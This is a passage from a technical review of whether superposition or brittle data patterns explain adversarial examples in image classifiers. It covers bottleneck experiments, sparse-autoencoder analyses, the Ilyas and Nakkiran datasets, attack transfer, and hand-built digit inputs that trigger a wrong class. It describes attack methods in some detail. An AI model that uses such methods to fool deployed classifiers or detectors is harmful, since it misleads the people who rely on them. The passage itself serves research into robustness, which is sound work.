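The correlation falls in every row as the bottleneck widens. On CIFAR-10, it drops from 0.89 with two dimensions (m/k = 0.2) to 0.16 with ten (m/k = 1.0). The drop is smaller for larger perturbations. With a budget of 8 instead of 2, the ViT's correlation on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.78 to 0.30.

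The ResNet-50 showed the same trend even though its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images stayed between 94 and 97 percent at every bottleneck width. The ViT's accuracy varied much more, from 59 percent with a two-dimensional bottleneck to 89 percent with ten dimensions, so its trend alone could have come from comparing bad classifiers with good ones. The MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, also showed the trend.

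### What the correlation measures

The two profiles are less independent than they look, because both pass through the head. Near a given image, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the pixels into the resulting change in h. The perturbation then moves h by about u = Jδ, and since z_c = w_c · h,

a_c = w_c · u

The lists a and r apply the same readouts to two vectors, u and w_t − w_s. The vector u is the movement that the attack caused in the bottleneck, and w_t − w_s is the direction from the source readout to the target readout. The correlation between the lists is high when the two vectors point the same way. The nonlinear layers before the head affect the result only through u.

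In a very narrow bottleneck, u and w_t − w_s almost inevitably point in roughly the same direction. With two dimensions, u must have a positive component along w_t − w_s to raise the target's score relative to the source's. If the ten class directions are evenly spaced around a circle, a random movement that meets this condition gives an average correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64, across all ten classes. Excluding the source and target when they are neighbours raises it to about 0.7. Even spacing seems to describe the trained ViTs well, since their class directions had a mean absolute cosine of 0.61 with each other, the same value even spacing would give.

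The measured 0.89 should be compared with this baseline of roughly 0.7, not with zero. It is still higher, so the attacks move towards the target more directly than they have to. Stevinson and colleagues don't report an image baseline using random perturbations that happen to succeed, like the one in the replication of their toy experiments, which would have been useful here.

The low correlation at m = 10 also has a geometric explanation. In nine or more dimensions, ten directions can all be equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/9 between every pair. The measured average was 0.12 in absolute value, close to 1/9. If all the overlaps are equal, then r_c is −1/9 minus −1/9, or zero, for every bystander class, so there is no pattern for a to match. The directions still overlap slightly, but moving from one class to another no longer favours any third class. A low correlation therefore means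 that attacks have few systematic side effects on other classes, not that attacks are harder.

The experiments confirm that the head's geometry affects which other scores change during an attack. I don't think the 0.89 shows that interference explains 89 percent of any effect, or that it explains why the attack succeeded.

### Narrow representations without a bottleneck layer

Most deployed classifiers have no added bottleneck, but training can produce a similar effect by leaving most of a wide layer's dimensions almost unused. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with weight decay, a standard training setting that pushes weights towards zero. They trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with no bottleneck and estimated each model's effective dimension, the number of principal components needed to cover 95 percent of the variance in its activations.

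| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation of a and r | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The layer has 384 dimensions throughout, but as its effective dimension falls from 29 to 6, the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation rises most steeply between 10 and 9 effective dimensions, close to the point where ten directions can no longer stay equally far apart.

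Stevinson and colleagues conclude that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently make networks vulnerable. The table doesn't establish that, because they report no robust accuracy for these models. The strongest weight decay is also 20 times the 0.1 they use in their other image experiments, and at 0.1 the head's geometry predicts almost nothing about the bystander classes. Classifiers with many more classes may differ, even with ordinary settings. ResNet-18 has about half as many dimensions as classes, and at that ratio the correlations for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

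### Wider bottlenecks didn't stop the attacks

If overlap in the head made these networks vulnerable, widening the bottleneck should have made them more robust, as it did in the toy classifier. Stevinson and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 ViTs' robust accuracy and their accuracy under 15 common image corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of originally correct answers that the attack made wrong.

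| m | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy | Correct answers lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 85% |

Robust accuracy changes little with how well the head's geometry predicts the side effects. The attack removes 80 percent of correct answers where the geometry predicts the side effects best and 85 percent where it barely predicts them.

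Stevinson and colleagues also use these figures to answer another objection, that narrow bottlenecks make networks more fragile simply by making them weaker. At every width, accuracy on corrupted images is 85 to 87 percent of clean accuracy, while robust accuracy is low. They argue that a general loss of capacity would have lowered both together, so the pattern better fits a specific geometric weakness. Shi and colleagues agree that the different trends help distinguish adversarial vulnerability from a general loss of predictive ability.

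That argument works against the capacity explanation, but the same figures are a problem for the superposition account. Reducing overlap at the head by a factor of five, on the researchers' measure, did not protect the network, and the ViTs were still easy to attack at m = 10.

The experiment could miss a real benefit for two reasons. First, the attack may be so strong that it defeats nearly every network, in which case a smaller budget might reveal differences. Second, the network with m = 2 classifies only the easier images correctly. Those images probably have larger margins and are harder to attack, so its 80 percent may understate how vulnerable it is. The ResNet-50s would be a fairer comparison because their clean accuracy barely changes with width, but Stevinson and colleagues don't report robust accuracy for them.

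The algebra above suggests another reason why the head might matter so little. The head's geometry determines how far h must move before the answer changes, but the earlier layers determine, through J, how far a small change in the pixels can move h. If those layers turn tiny pixel changes into large movements of h, an attack will succeed even when the class directions are as far apart as possible. Stevinson and colleagues did not control the overlap between features in those layers, so robust accuracy at the head can't show whether that overlap is the main cause of the vulnerability or has little to do with it.

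### Looking for overlap in earlier layers

In these layers, researchers can only estimate overlap indirectly. Gorton and Lewis did this with ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was trained normally, and the rest were trained adversarially against perturbations of length 1, 3 or 5. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of each of the four main stages, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active coefficients per activation. At each limit, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

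Gorton and Lewis interpret a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. A layer with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, more of them are active at once, and the SAE is more likely to confuse one with another. They add that they can't think of any other change in the network that would lower the error.

At least two things besides interference could affect an SAE's error. The first is the number of features active at once. Imagine a layer with 512 orthogonal features, of which 100 are active on a typical image. The features don't interfere, but an SAE limited to 32 coefficients per image must still leave out most of the active ones. If adversarial training makes a network drop weak features, as it did in Elimadi's toy models, the SAE has fewer features to represent and its error falls, whether or not attackers had been exploiting overlap.

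The second is that the activations may vary along fewer dimensions. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) found evidence of this in the language model GPT-2 Small. Elimadi continued training two copies of the model on the same billion tokens, one normally and one with attacks on its input token vectors, then trained SAEs on an intermediate layer of each. The SAE error was 2.65 percent lower for the robust copy, and 26 percent fewer SAE features were active on a test of working out which of two named people a sentence refers to.

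Elimadi also used a measure that needs no SAE, the rate at which variance falls from one principal component to the next. This rate rose with the strength of adversarial training, so the robust models' activations were more concentrated in their leading dimensions. He takes this as confirmation that the SAE result is not an artefact, which seems right. But such concentration could also lower an SAE's error without reducing overlap. In the weight-decay experiment, interference between classes *increased* as activations became concentrated in fewer dimensions. Gorton and Lewis would still count this concentration as evidence of less superposition if it made the activations easier to reconstruct.

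Bereska and colleagues used a different estimate and got a more complicated answer. They calculate each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F measures how many features share the activation. It is 50 when 50 features have equal shares and close to 1 when one feature accounts for nearly all the activation. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut F by up to half in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers, and increased it up to fourfold in the deepest layers. The increase disappeared in a network a quarter as wide.

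They attribute this to how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. In smaller networks, adversarial training increased F up to twofold on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60 percent on ten-class tasks. If this explanation is right, the results for the two ResNet-18s need not conflict, because distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes is much harder for the network than distinguishing CIFAR-10's ten.

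Bereska and colleagues' results contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces the number of features. They say their findings also contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, but this does not follow, because their feature count, F, does not measure the angles between directions. A network could represent more features and still be safer if it arranged their directions so that an attacker could not make the overlaps add up. The toy models that Gorton and Lewis trained against attacks were safer than their number of features would predict.

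Not every kind of robustness training changes SAE measurements. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT on blurred or noisy images, which are not worst-case attacks despite the paper's title. Training with the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 65 to 75 percent, but the similarity between the SAE features of an image and those of its blurred copy barely changed. This fits the idea that resisting blur and resisting attacks are different problems, although Gao and colleagues compared feature activations rather than reconstruction errors.

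### Do extra active features mean interference?

Gorton and Lewis also used their SAEs to count the active features in 100,000 images attacked with PGD and with a simpler method that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. If an attack works by activating many overlapping features, the attacked image should have more active features than the original.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Original images | Single-step attack | PGD |
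|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

Under PGD, the number at the last stage rises from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference accumulates because false readings in one layer cause more false readings in the next. They also suggest that PGD's repeated steps exploit this better than a single step can.

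The single-step attack is a problem for this interpretation because it adds only two active features at the last stage, yet such attacks often fool ordinary networks. Gorton and Lewis don't report how often either attack succeeded, so we can't tell whether the extra features accompany successful attacks or just stronger ones.

The extra features may also only reflect unusual activations. An SAE learns from the activations of normal images and turns a coefficient on when its input passes a learned threshold. PGD can keep increasing the loss after the answer has changed, which may push the activations far outside their normal range. Larger activations would pass more thresholds even if the network's own feature directions were orthogonal. Useful controls would include random noise, drawings or other unfamiliar images, and PGD attacks that stop as soon as the answer changes. The evidence for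 interference would be much stronger if the extra features appeared only in successful attacks and their directions overlapped with the target's.

The cause of the unusual activity matters less for detecting attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that process both images and text. It scores an image by the attack-related SAE features at several layers, averages the scores, and sets its alarm threshold using only clean images. It uses several layers because pixel noise should mainly disturb early features, while attacks that alter a patch or the meaning of an image should show up most clearly in deeper layers. If so, analyzing the head detects many attacks only after most of their effects have occurred in earlier layers.

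Stevinson and colleagues made a preliminary study of intermediate layers in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They took 10,000 images that the model classified correctly before an attack and incorrectly afterwards. They replaced the activations at one layer at a time with an SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. If the attack depended on details that the SAE could not represent, the replacement should have undone it.

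Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction mostly didn't undo the attack. With the SAE at layer 2, 5 or 8, accuracy on attacked images rose from zero to only 1 or 2 percent, while accuracy on the originals stayed at 99 percent. At layer 11, accuracy on attacked images rose to 11 percent, but accuracy on the originals fell to 86 percent. Random noise alone left accuracy at 98 percent. The SAE's dictionary can therefore express most of the change that fools the model, so it is reasonable to look for the attack among SAE features. But the dictionary has 49,152 directions for a 768-dimensional layer, so it may be flexible enough to reproduce many kinds of unusual activation, including ones unrelated to overlapping features.

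## Do adversarial examples come from brittle patterns in the data or from crowded representations?

The experiments on image classifiers showed that overlapping class directions affect an attack's side effects, but not that the overlap makes the attack work. The best-known rival explanation doesn't involve feature directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label, although people can't see them and small perturbations can reverse them. A classifier trained only for accuracy learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker then reverses them.

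### Useful and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network represents it. They consider two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and scale each f to have an average of zero and a variance of one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows for each input:

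E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, so an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong label.

A small example shows why an accurate classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is the label y (1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is 0.1y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second number predicts the label almost perfectly because its noise is only a fifth of its signal. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its signal divided by the variance of its noise, so it outputs the sign of x₁ + 250x₂. A typical input with y = 1 is (1, 0.1), which scores 26. If an attacker lowers the second number by 0.2, the score becomes −24 and the classifier gives the wrong label. This attack would not affect a classifier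 that ignored the second number, but that classifier would be right only 84 percent of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case, with normally distributed data. The classifier in the example has two dimensions for two features, so there is no superposition, and its weakness comes entirely from the data. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, the weakness instead comes entirely from how the narrower networks encode the data, because a network with enough dimensions solves the same task with no adversarial examples. Both mechanisms are therefore possible, and the dispute is about which one matters in real networks.

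### Training on altered images

Ilyas and colleagues tested their account by building new training sets from CIFAR-10. In the first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They couldn't identify these directly, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each training image x, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced activations similar to those of x in the robust network's last hidden layer. They gave the result x's label. The new image shares the features of x that the robust network responds to, but its other patterns come from an unrelated image and shouldn't predict the label. They made a control set the same way with an ordinary network.

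They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on the original test images. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under perturbations of length 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training method and data | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
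| Ordinary, images filtered by ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 4.5 to 48.2 percent at the smaller budget. This result is hard to explain if vulnerability depends only on the network and the training method.

Later tests found much less protection against attacks that can change every pixel slightly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, to test a network trained on filtered images. Its robust accuracy was 12.4 percent when each pixel could change by up to 4 on the 255-point scale. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found only 2.0 percent at a limit of 8, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the filtered images still contain non-robust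 features, which would explain the gap without contradicting the original account.

In the second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, added a perturbation of length 0.5 that made an ordinary network classify the image as the target, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled ones.

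With randomly chosen targets, the new network correctly classified 63.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10 percent, and 87.9 percent on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In a harder version of the experiment, every label moved to the next class in the list, so the visible content of the images taught a consistent but wrong rule and only the perturbation favoured the right one. The new network still scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it followed the wrong rule on only 16.2 percent of test images. When a robust network supplied the perturbations instead, the result reversed, and the new network gave the right label on 5.8 percent of test images and the shifted label on 65.5 percent.

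The perturbations must therefore contain something that helps to classify normal images. It might be a faint trace of something people can see, such as cat fur, rather than an invisible pattern. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-label experiment. They explain the shifted-label results less convincingly, because they would have to outweigh the clearly visible content of the same images.

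*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images also contain useful non-robust features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes unaltered test images that robust models classify better than standard ones do, apparently because non-robust features that are useful on average mislead the standard models on these images.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks don't use brittle patterns in the data. He attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 while requiring ten other networks, trained the same way from different random starting points, to keep giving the right answer. Each step of the attack moved the image towards the target class for the first network and towards the true class for the other ten.

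When no pixel could change by more than 8, Nakkiran's attacks fooled the first network 98.6 percent of the time, almost as often as PGD did. But they transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, with both kinds of attack. A new network trained on his attacks classified 2.5 percent of normal images correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9 percent, which is what a person would have learned to do from those images.

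With PGD, the new network was right 23.7 percent of the time and predicted the shifted label 40.4 percent of the time. In this setting, the visible content influenced predictions more than the perturbations did, even with ordinary attacks, although the network clearly learned something from the perturbations. When the total length of the perturbation was limited, as in the original experiment, the two figures were 33.2 and 27.3 percent. The effect is real, but its strength depends a good deal on the attack.

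Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can solve the task even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so the weakness here came from fitting the wrong labels.

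Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. As long as some do, fixing the other faults won't make the problem go away. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks didn't transfer to other models and that models trained on them learned nothing useful, as their account would predict for attacks that contain no useful pattern.

Both kinds of attack seem to occur in practice. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four others trained the same way. A small change indicates that the attack exploited a fault specific to the first network, which they call an adversarial bug. Weak attacks on ordinary networks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed patterns that all the networks used. The bugs were also much more fragile. Small random crops,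 rotations and colour changes restored the original class for 86 percent of attacks designed not to transfer to other networks, but for only about 5 percent of PGD attacks.

### Other ways of learning from images

Li and colleagues question whether the hidden patterns are useful. Every test by Ilyas and colleagues used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in a similar way, but trained networks on them without labels. Each network learned either to recognise altered copies of the same image, to fill in missing patches, or to remove noise. They then used linear probes to measure how much each network had learned about the classes.

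Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on normal images. The lowest ratio across supervised learning and the three other methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, much like a backdoor trigger, which also predicts a label but has no meaningful connection to it.

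This is a good reason not to think of the patterns as hidden properties of dogs and cats, but it doesn't refute the claim that they predict labels in supervised learning, where most of the attacks in this debate take place. A method that trains without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them.

### How superposition could produce the same result

Gorton and Lewis list the mislabelled-data result among six phenomena that superposition might explain. They suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on normal images, so a network trained on the attacks learns something that works on normal images too. They don't test this, but the toy classifier shows how it could happen.

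In that classifier, the best attack from class s to class t adds a perturbation proportional to W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). Suppose the labels are random and this vector has about the same length for every pair of classes. The average perturbation on inputs with the label t is then proportional to W_eᵀ(w_t − w̄), where w̄ is the average of all the readouts. The original inputs have no connection with their random labels, so a new classifier can learn only from the perturbations. If it uses the average perturbation as its template for class t, its score for that class on a clean input x is proportional to

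(w_t − w̄) · W_e x = z_t − z̄

The z's are the attacked network's scores, and z̄ is their average. Subtracting z̄ from every score doesn't change which is highest, so the new classifier gives the same answers as the attacked network. It is just as accurate on clean inputs, even though most of its training labels were wrong.

In this calculation, a new network can learn the original network's decision rule from the perturbations whether or not the directions overlap. Success with random labels is therefore weak evidence for either account over the other. With shifted labels, the network can also learn a wrong rule from the inputs themselves, and the calculation doesn't determine which rule its predictions would follow.

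According to Ilyas and colleagues, some patterns in the data are themselves brittle, so any network that relies on them is vulnerable, however wide its layers are. In the superposition account, brittleness depends on how the network encodes a feature. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it orthogonal to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle in a network where it interferes with them.

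The formal definitions don't distinguish these cases. A readout with interference is a function of the input that correlates with the label on normal data, and an attacker may be able to reverse it, so it can count as a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their definition also covers combinations of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. They say their experiments rule out such combinations, because if these were responsible, networks trained on the mislabelled images would not do well on normal ones. This argument holds if the attack changes only the useless part. In the earlier three-class example, however, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 followed g = (−1, 1, √2). It raised the real evidence for class 2 as well as the interfering evidence for class 3, and a new network could learn from the real evidence.

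Older explanations are compatible with both accounts. In 2015 Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up. Ilyas and colleagues object that some adversarial examples violate this linearity and that less linear networks are no more robust. Others have studied the shape of decision boundaries and why they pass so close to the data. Stevinson and colleagues see their work as adding detail to both the linearity and the boundary explanations. In their toy classifier, the boundary between two classes is perpendicular to the difference between their class directions, w_t − w_s, so these directions determine which small changes cross it.

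### Experiments that could separate the accounts

One way to test the two accounts is to change the encoding while keeping the data fixed. If the vulnerability comes from patterns in the data, it should persist. The toy experiment made this change by giving one class an orthogonal direction, and attacks between the other classes then did not affect that class's inputs. Gorton and Lewis say that nobody can yet control superposition this way in a real network. Widening the bottleneck in the image classifiers came closest. It hardly changed robust accuracy, which slightly favours the data account, but it controlled overlap only in the head.

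The reverse test changes the data and keeps the architecture and training method. Ilyas and colleagues did this with their filtered images, and robustness improved. But superposition might have fallen as well, because a network trained on fewer useful patterns has fewer features to represent, much as Elimadi's toy models did after adversarial training. Less superposition could then accompany robustness without causing it. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis compared the overlap between features in networks trained on the filtered and original images, which could show whether superposition fell.

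A third test would remove all the real evidence for the target class from each perturbation, then train a new network on what remains. In the three-class example, only the change to feature 3 would be left. The new network would learn that feature 3 indicates class 2, which is false on clean inputs, so its accuracy on them should be poor. If useful patterns in the data explain the attack, enough should remain to learn from after the visible evidence is removed. The experiment is easy in the toy classifier, but nobody knows how to separate the two parts in photographs. Nakkiran's attacks may come close, since they keep what fools one network and discard what would fool the others. They could come from interference peculiar to one network, or from the kind of overfitting he produced with black and white squares. Measuring whether they follow the overlaps between that network's class directions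 would help to decide which, but he didn't measure this.

A researcher who reviewed the debate in 2023 concluded that adversarial examples come mostly from useful patterns, and raised several objections to the toy-model evidence of Elhage and colleagues. The first was that the evidence showed only a correlation, since a network that has to learn more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to use. This criticism was fair, but the later experiment with one orthogonal class partly addresses it, because it changed the overlap of one class while keeping the number of classes the same.

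The reviewer also objected to measuring superposition by the size of the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant raises the measured number of features per dimension without changing the classification. A commenter replied that the toy model uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling them would increase its error. Elhage and colleagues also used a second measure, which doesn't depend on scale and gave broadly similar results. The reviewer accepted the clarification, but the objection still applies to using the measure on ordinary classifiers.

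The objection the reviewer considered most important concerned network shape. If narrow layers are more crowded and crowding causes vulnerability, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters and similar performance, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. The commenter asked why deep, narrow networks should have more superposition, since two networks that learn the same features with the same number of neurons ought to be about equally crowded. The reviewer answered that a narrow layer must carry more information per neuron than a wide one if both carry the same amount about an input.

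The reviewer's answer is reasonable for a single layer, but it doesn't establish that layers in the two kinds of network carry the same information. A deep network can compute some features late and discard others early, so each layer may need to represent fewer at once. Depth also changes how a small perturbation grows through the network. The finding counts against the simple rule that narrower networks are more vulnerable. To test the superposition account itself, researchers would also have to measure how much features overlap in each layer.

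### Why attacks transfer

Transfer is a better test because both accounts are meant to explain it. Attacks often transfer even between networks with different architectures and separately chosen training data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that if the useful patterns are in the data, different networks will learn many of the same ones, so an attack that reverses a pattern will work on every network that relies on it.

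"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same brittle patterns. The paper tested this by training five architectures on images that had been perturbed using a ResNet-50 and given shifted labels. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's attacks fooled most often. This fits the paper's explanation, but results from five architectures can't rule out a common cause. An architecture that represents images much as a ResNet-50 does might both learn more from its attacks and be more vulnerable to them, whether the networks share brittle patterns, the same overlaps between features, or both.

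The superposition account makes a more exact prediction, based on the earlier point that rotating all the directions and readouts together leaves the best attack unchanged. If a matrix Q rotates or reflects those of one toy classifier to give those of another, then W_e′ = QW_e and w_c′ = Qw_c for every class c, and QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The best attack on the second network follows

(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

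This is also the best attack on the first network, a result that Stevinson and colleagues call Proposition 2.

To see whether similar arrangements make attacks transfer in practice, they trained toy networks on three kinds of data. In the first, evidence for each class appeared independently. In the second, they paired the classes, so that evidence for one tended to appear with evidence for its partner. In the third, they arranged the classes in a ring, so that evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs. They measured similarity by correlating the two networks' lists of cosines between class directions. The similarity column gives the range across networks of three sizes.

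| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 to 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.25 to 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.80 to 0.92 | 98% |

When classes are independent, each network can arrange its directions in many equally good ways, and an attack made for one arrangement usually fails on another. The ring allows so few arrangements that separately trained networks learn nearly the same one, apart from a rotation or reflection. The 2026 replication found the same order, although its figures for pairs and for the ring differed because it used different settings.

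The first row shows that training on the same data isn't enough for attacks to transfer. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account, since independent data contain no misleading patterns for the networks to share. The account might also explain the last row, because evidence for one class in the ring weakly predicts its neighbours, and a weak predictor is easy to reverse. The ring may also make inputs easier to attack, since the two strongest classes are often active together and the margin between them may be smaller. It would help to know how often random perturbations that fool one network also fool the other.

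Stevinson and colleagues attribute the arrangements to interference avoidance, meaning that features which often occur together should get directions that interfere as little as possible. In their paired data, partners became orthogonal, but the replication found that this depends on the width of the bottleneck. Partners stayed close to orthogonal in wider bottlenecks. In the narrowest, they turned towards each other as the coupling grew stronger, until each pair shared a single axis and roughly three directions were left for six classes.

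This resembles the alignment of "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' work, and it is a problem for interference avoidance as a general rule. It is consistent with Proposition 2, which applies to any shared arrangement, including one in which features have collapsed together. But it makes the cause of an overlap harder to interpret. The correlations determined which features shared an axis, but they shared one only when the network was short of dimensions, so the data and the crowding together caused the overlap.

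### Shared arrangements in image classifiers

Separately trained image classifiers also arrange their class directions in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks for each dataset and bottleneck width, measured the cosines between class directions in each network, and correlated these cosines across networks. For ViTs trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.99 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.80 with ten dimensions. It was between 0.89 and 0.99 for CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The arrangements reflect visual similarity, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes.

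These figures show that the heads are alike, but Proposition 2 also requires the encoders to match. In an image classifier, the encoder is everything between the pixels and the bottleneck, so two networks could have identical heads but respond to different pixel patterns. Stevinson and colleagues report transfer rates only for the toy networks, so the link between shared arrangements and transfer is untested in their image classifiers.

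The shared order also disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a ViT pretrained on about 14 million images in 21,843 classes and then on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. After further training on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was close to 100 percent, its class directions were about equally far apart, and their order varied at random from one run to the next. They suggest that the order normally comes from the classes a network confuses, so training would not push a network that makes almost no mistakes to place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "truck". Many practical classifiers start from large pretrained models, so we may not learn much about them from the agreement between small networks trained from scratch.

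Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3) but poorly between networks trained with different methods, even when the architecture was the same. This makes more sense if transfer depends on what the networks have learned to represent. If attacks exploited patterns that any network would learn from the images, the training method shouldn't matter so much. Different training methods might produce different features, different arrangements of the same features, or both, but Li and colleagues didn't compare the arrangements.

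The pretrained ViTs can help distinguish these possibilities. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, ten evenly spaced directions form a circle, and changing their order changes which classes interfere. If interference in the head controls transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between runs with different orders. If the attacks use patterns that all the networks learned from the same images, they should transfer well regardless of the order. The test needs a narrow bottleneck because with ten dimensions all the overlaps can be equal, and attacks could then transfer under either explanation.

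## Can a person build a recognisable input that triggers the wrong concept?

Most of the attacks described so far use a computer to calculate pixel changes too small to see. Someone who knew a network's feature directions might not need that calculation, because they could pick two or three recognisable things whose directions add up to the direction of something else. *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, by Wilkinson and Anley, reports a test of this idea on a network that reads handwritten digits. The work took 16 days of research time at the security company NCC Group. The paper is an undated, unfinished draft that cites work from 2025 and still contains reminders to add a graph and some labels.

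In theory, training does nothing to reduce interference between features that never appear together, so an attacker could combine them in one input to trigger the wrong concept. Such an input isn't quite an adversarial example, because the attacker builds it from scratch instead of slightly changing an existing one, and it may have no true label.

### A 3 and a 0 that make a 5

The network has two branches, which share their first and last layers:

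f = ReLU(Wx + b), then h = Ef, then f′ = ReLU(Eᵀh + c)

The first step turns the pixels x into 128 feature strengths, f. In the roomy branch, the output layer classifies the digit directly from f. In the squeezed branch, the matrix E compresses f into two numbers, h, and its transpose expands them into 128 recovered strengths, f′. The same output layer classifies the digit from f′. Training rewarded correct answers from both branches and penalised large feature strengths, so that few features would be active at once.

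The squeeze lowered accuracy on ordinary test digits only slightly, from 95.81 percent in the roomy branch to 94.34 percent in the squeezed branch.

Nearly 40 of the 128 features were in use, and most responded mainly to one digit. Wilkinson and Anley plotted the features' directions in the plane of h and saw that those for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. They contrast the nearly 40 features in use with the five or six that Elhage and colleagues' toy models fitted into two dimensions. The comparison is a little unfair because this network isn't trained to make f′ match f, so features for the same digit can share a direction without hurting the classification.

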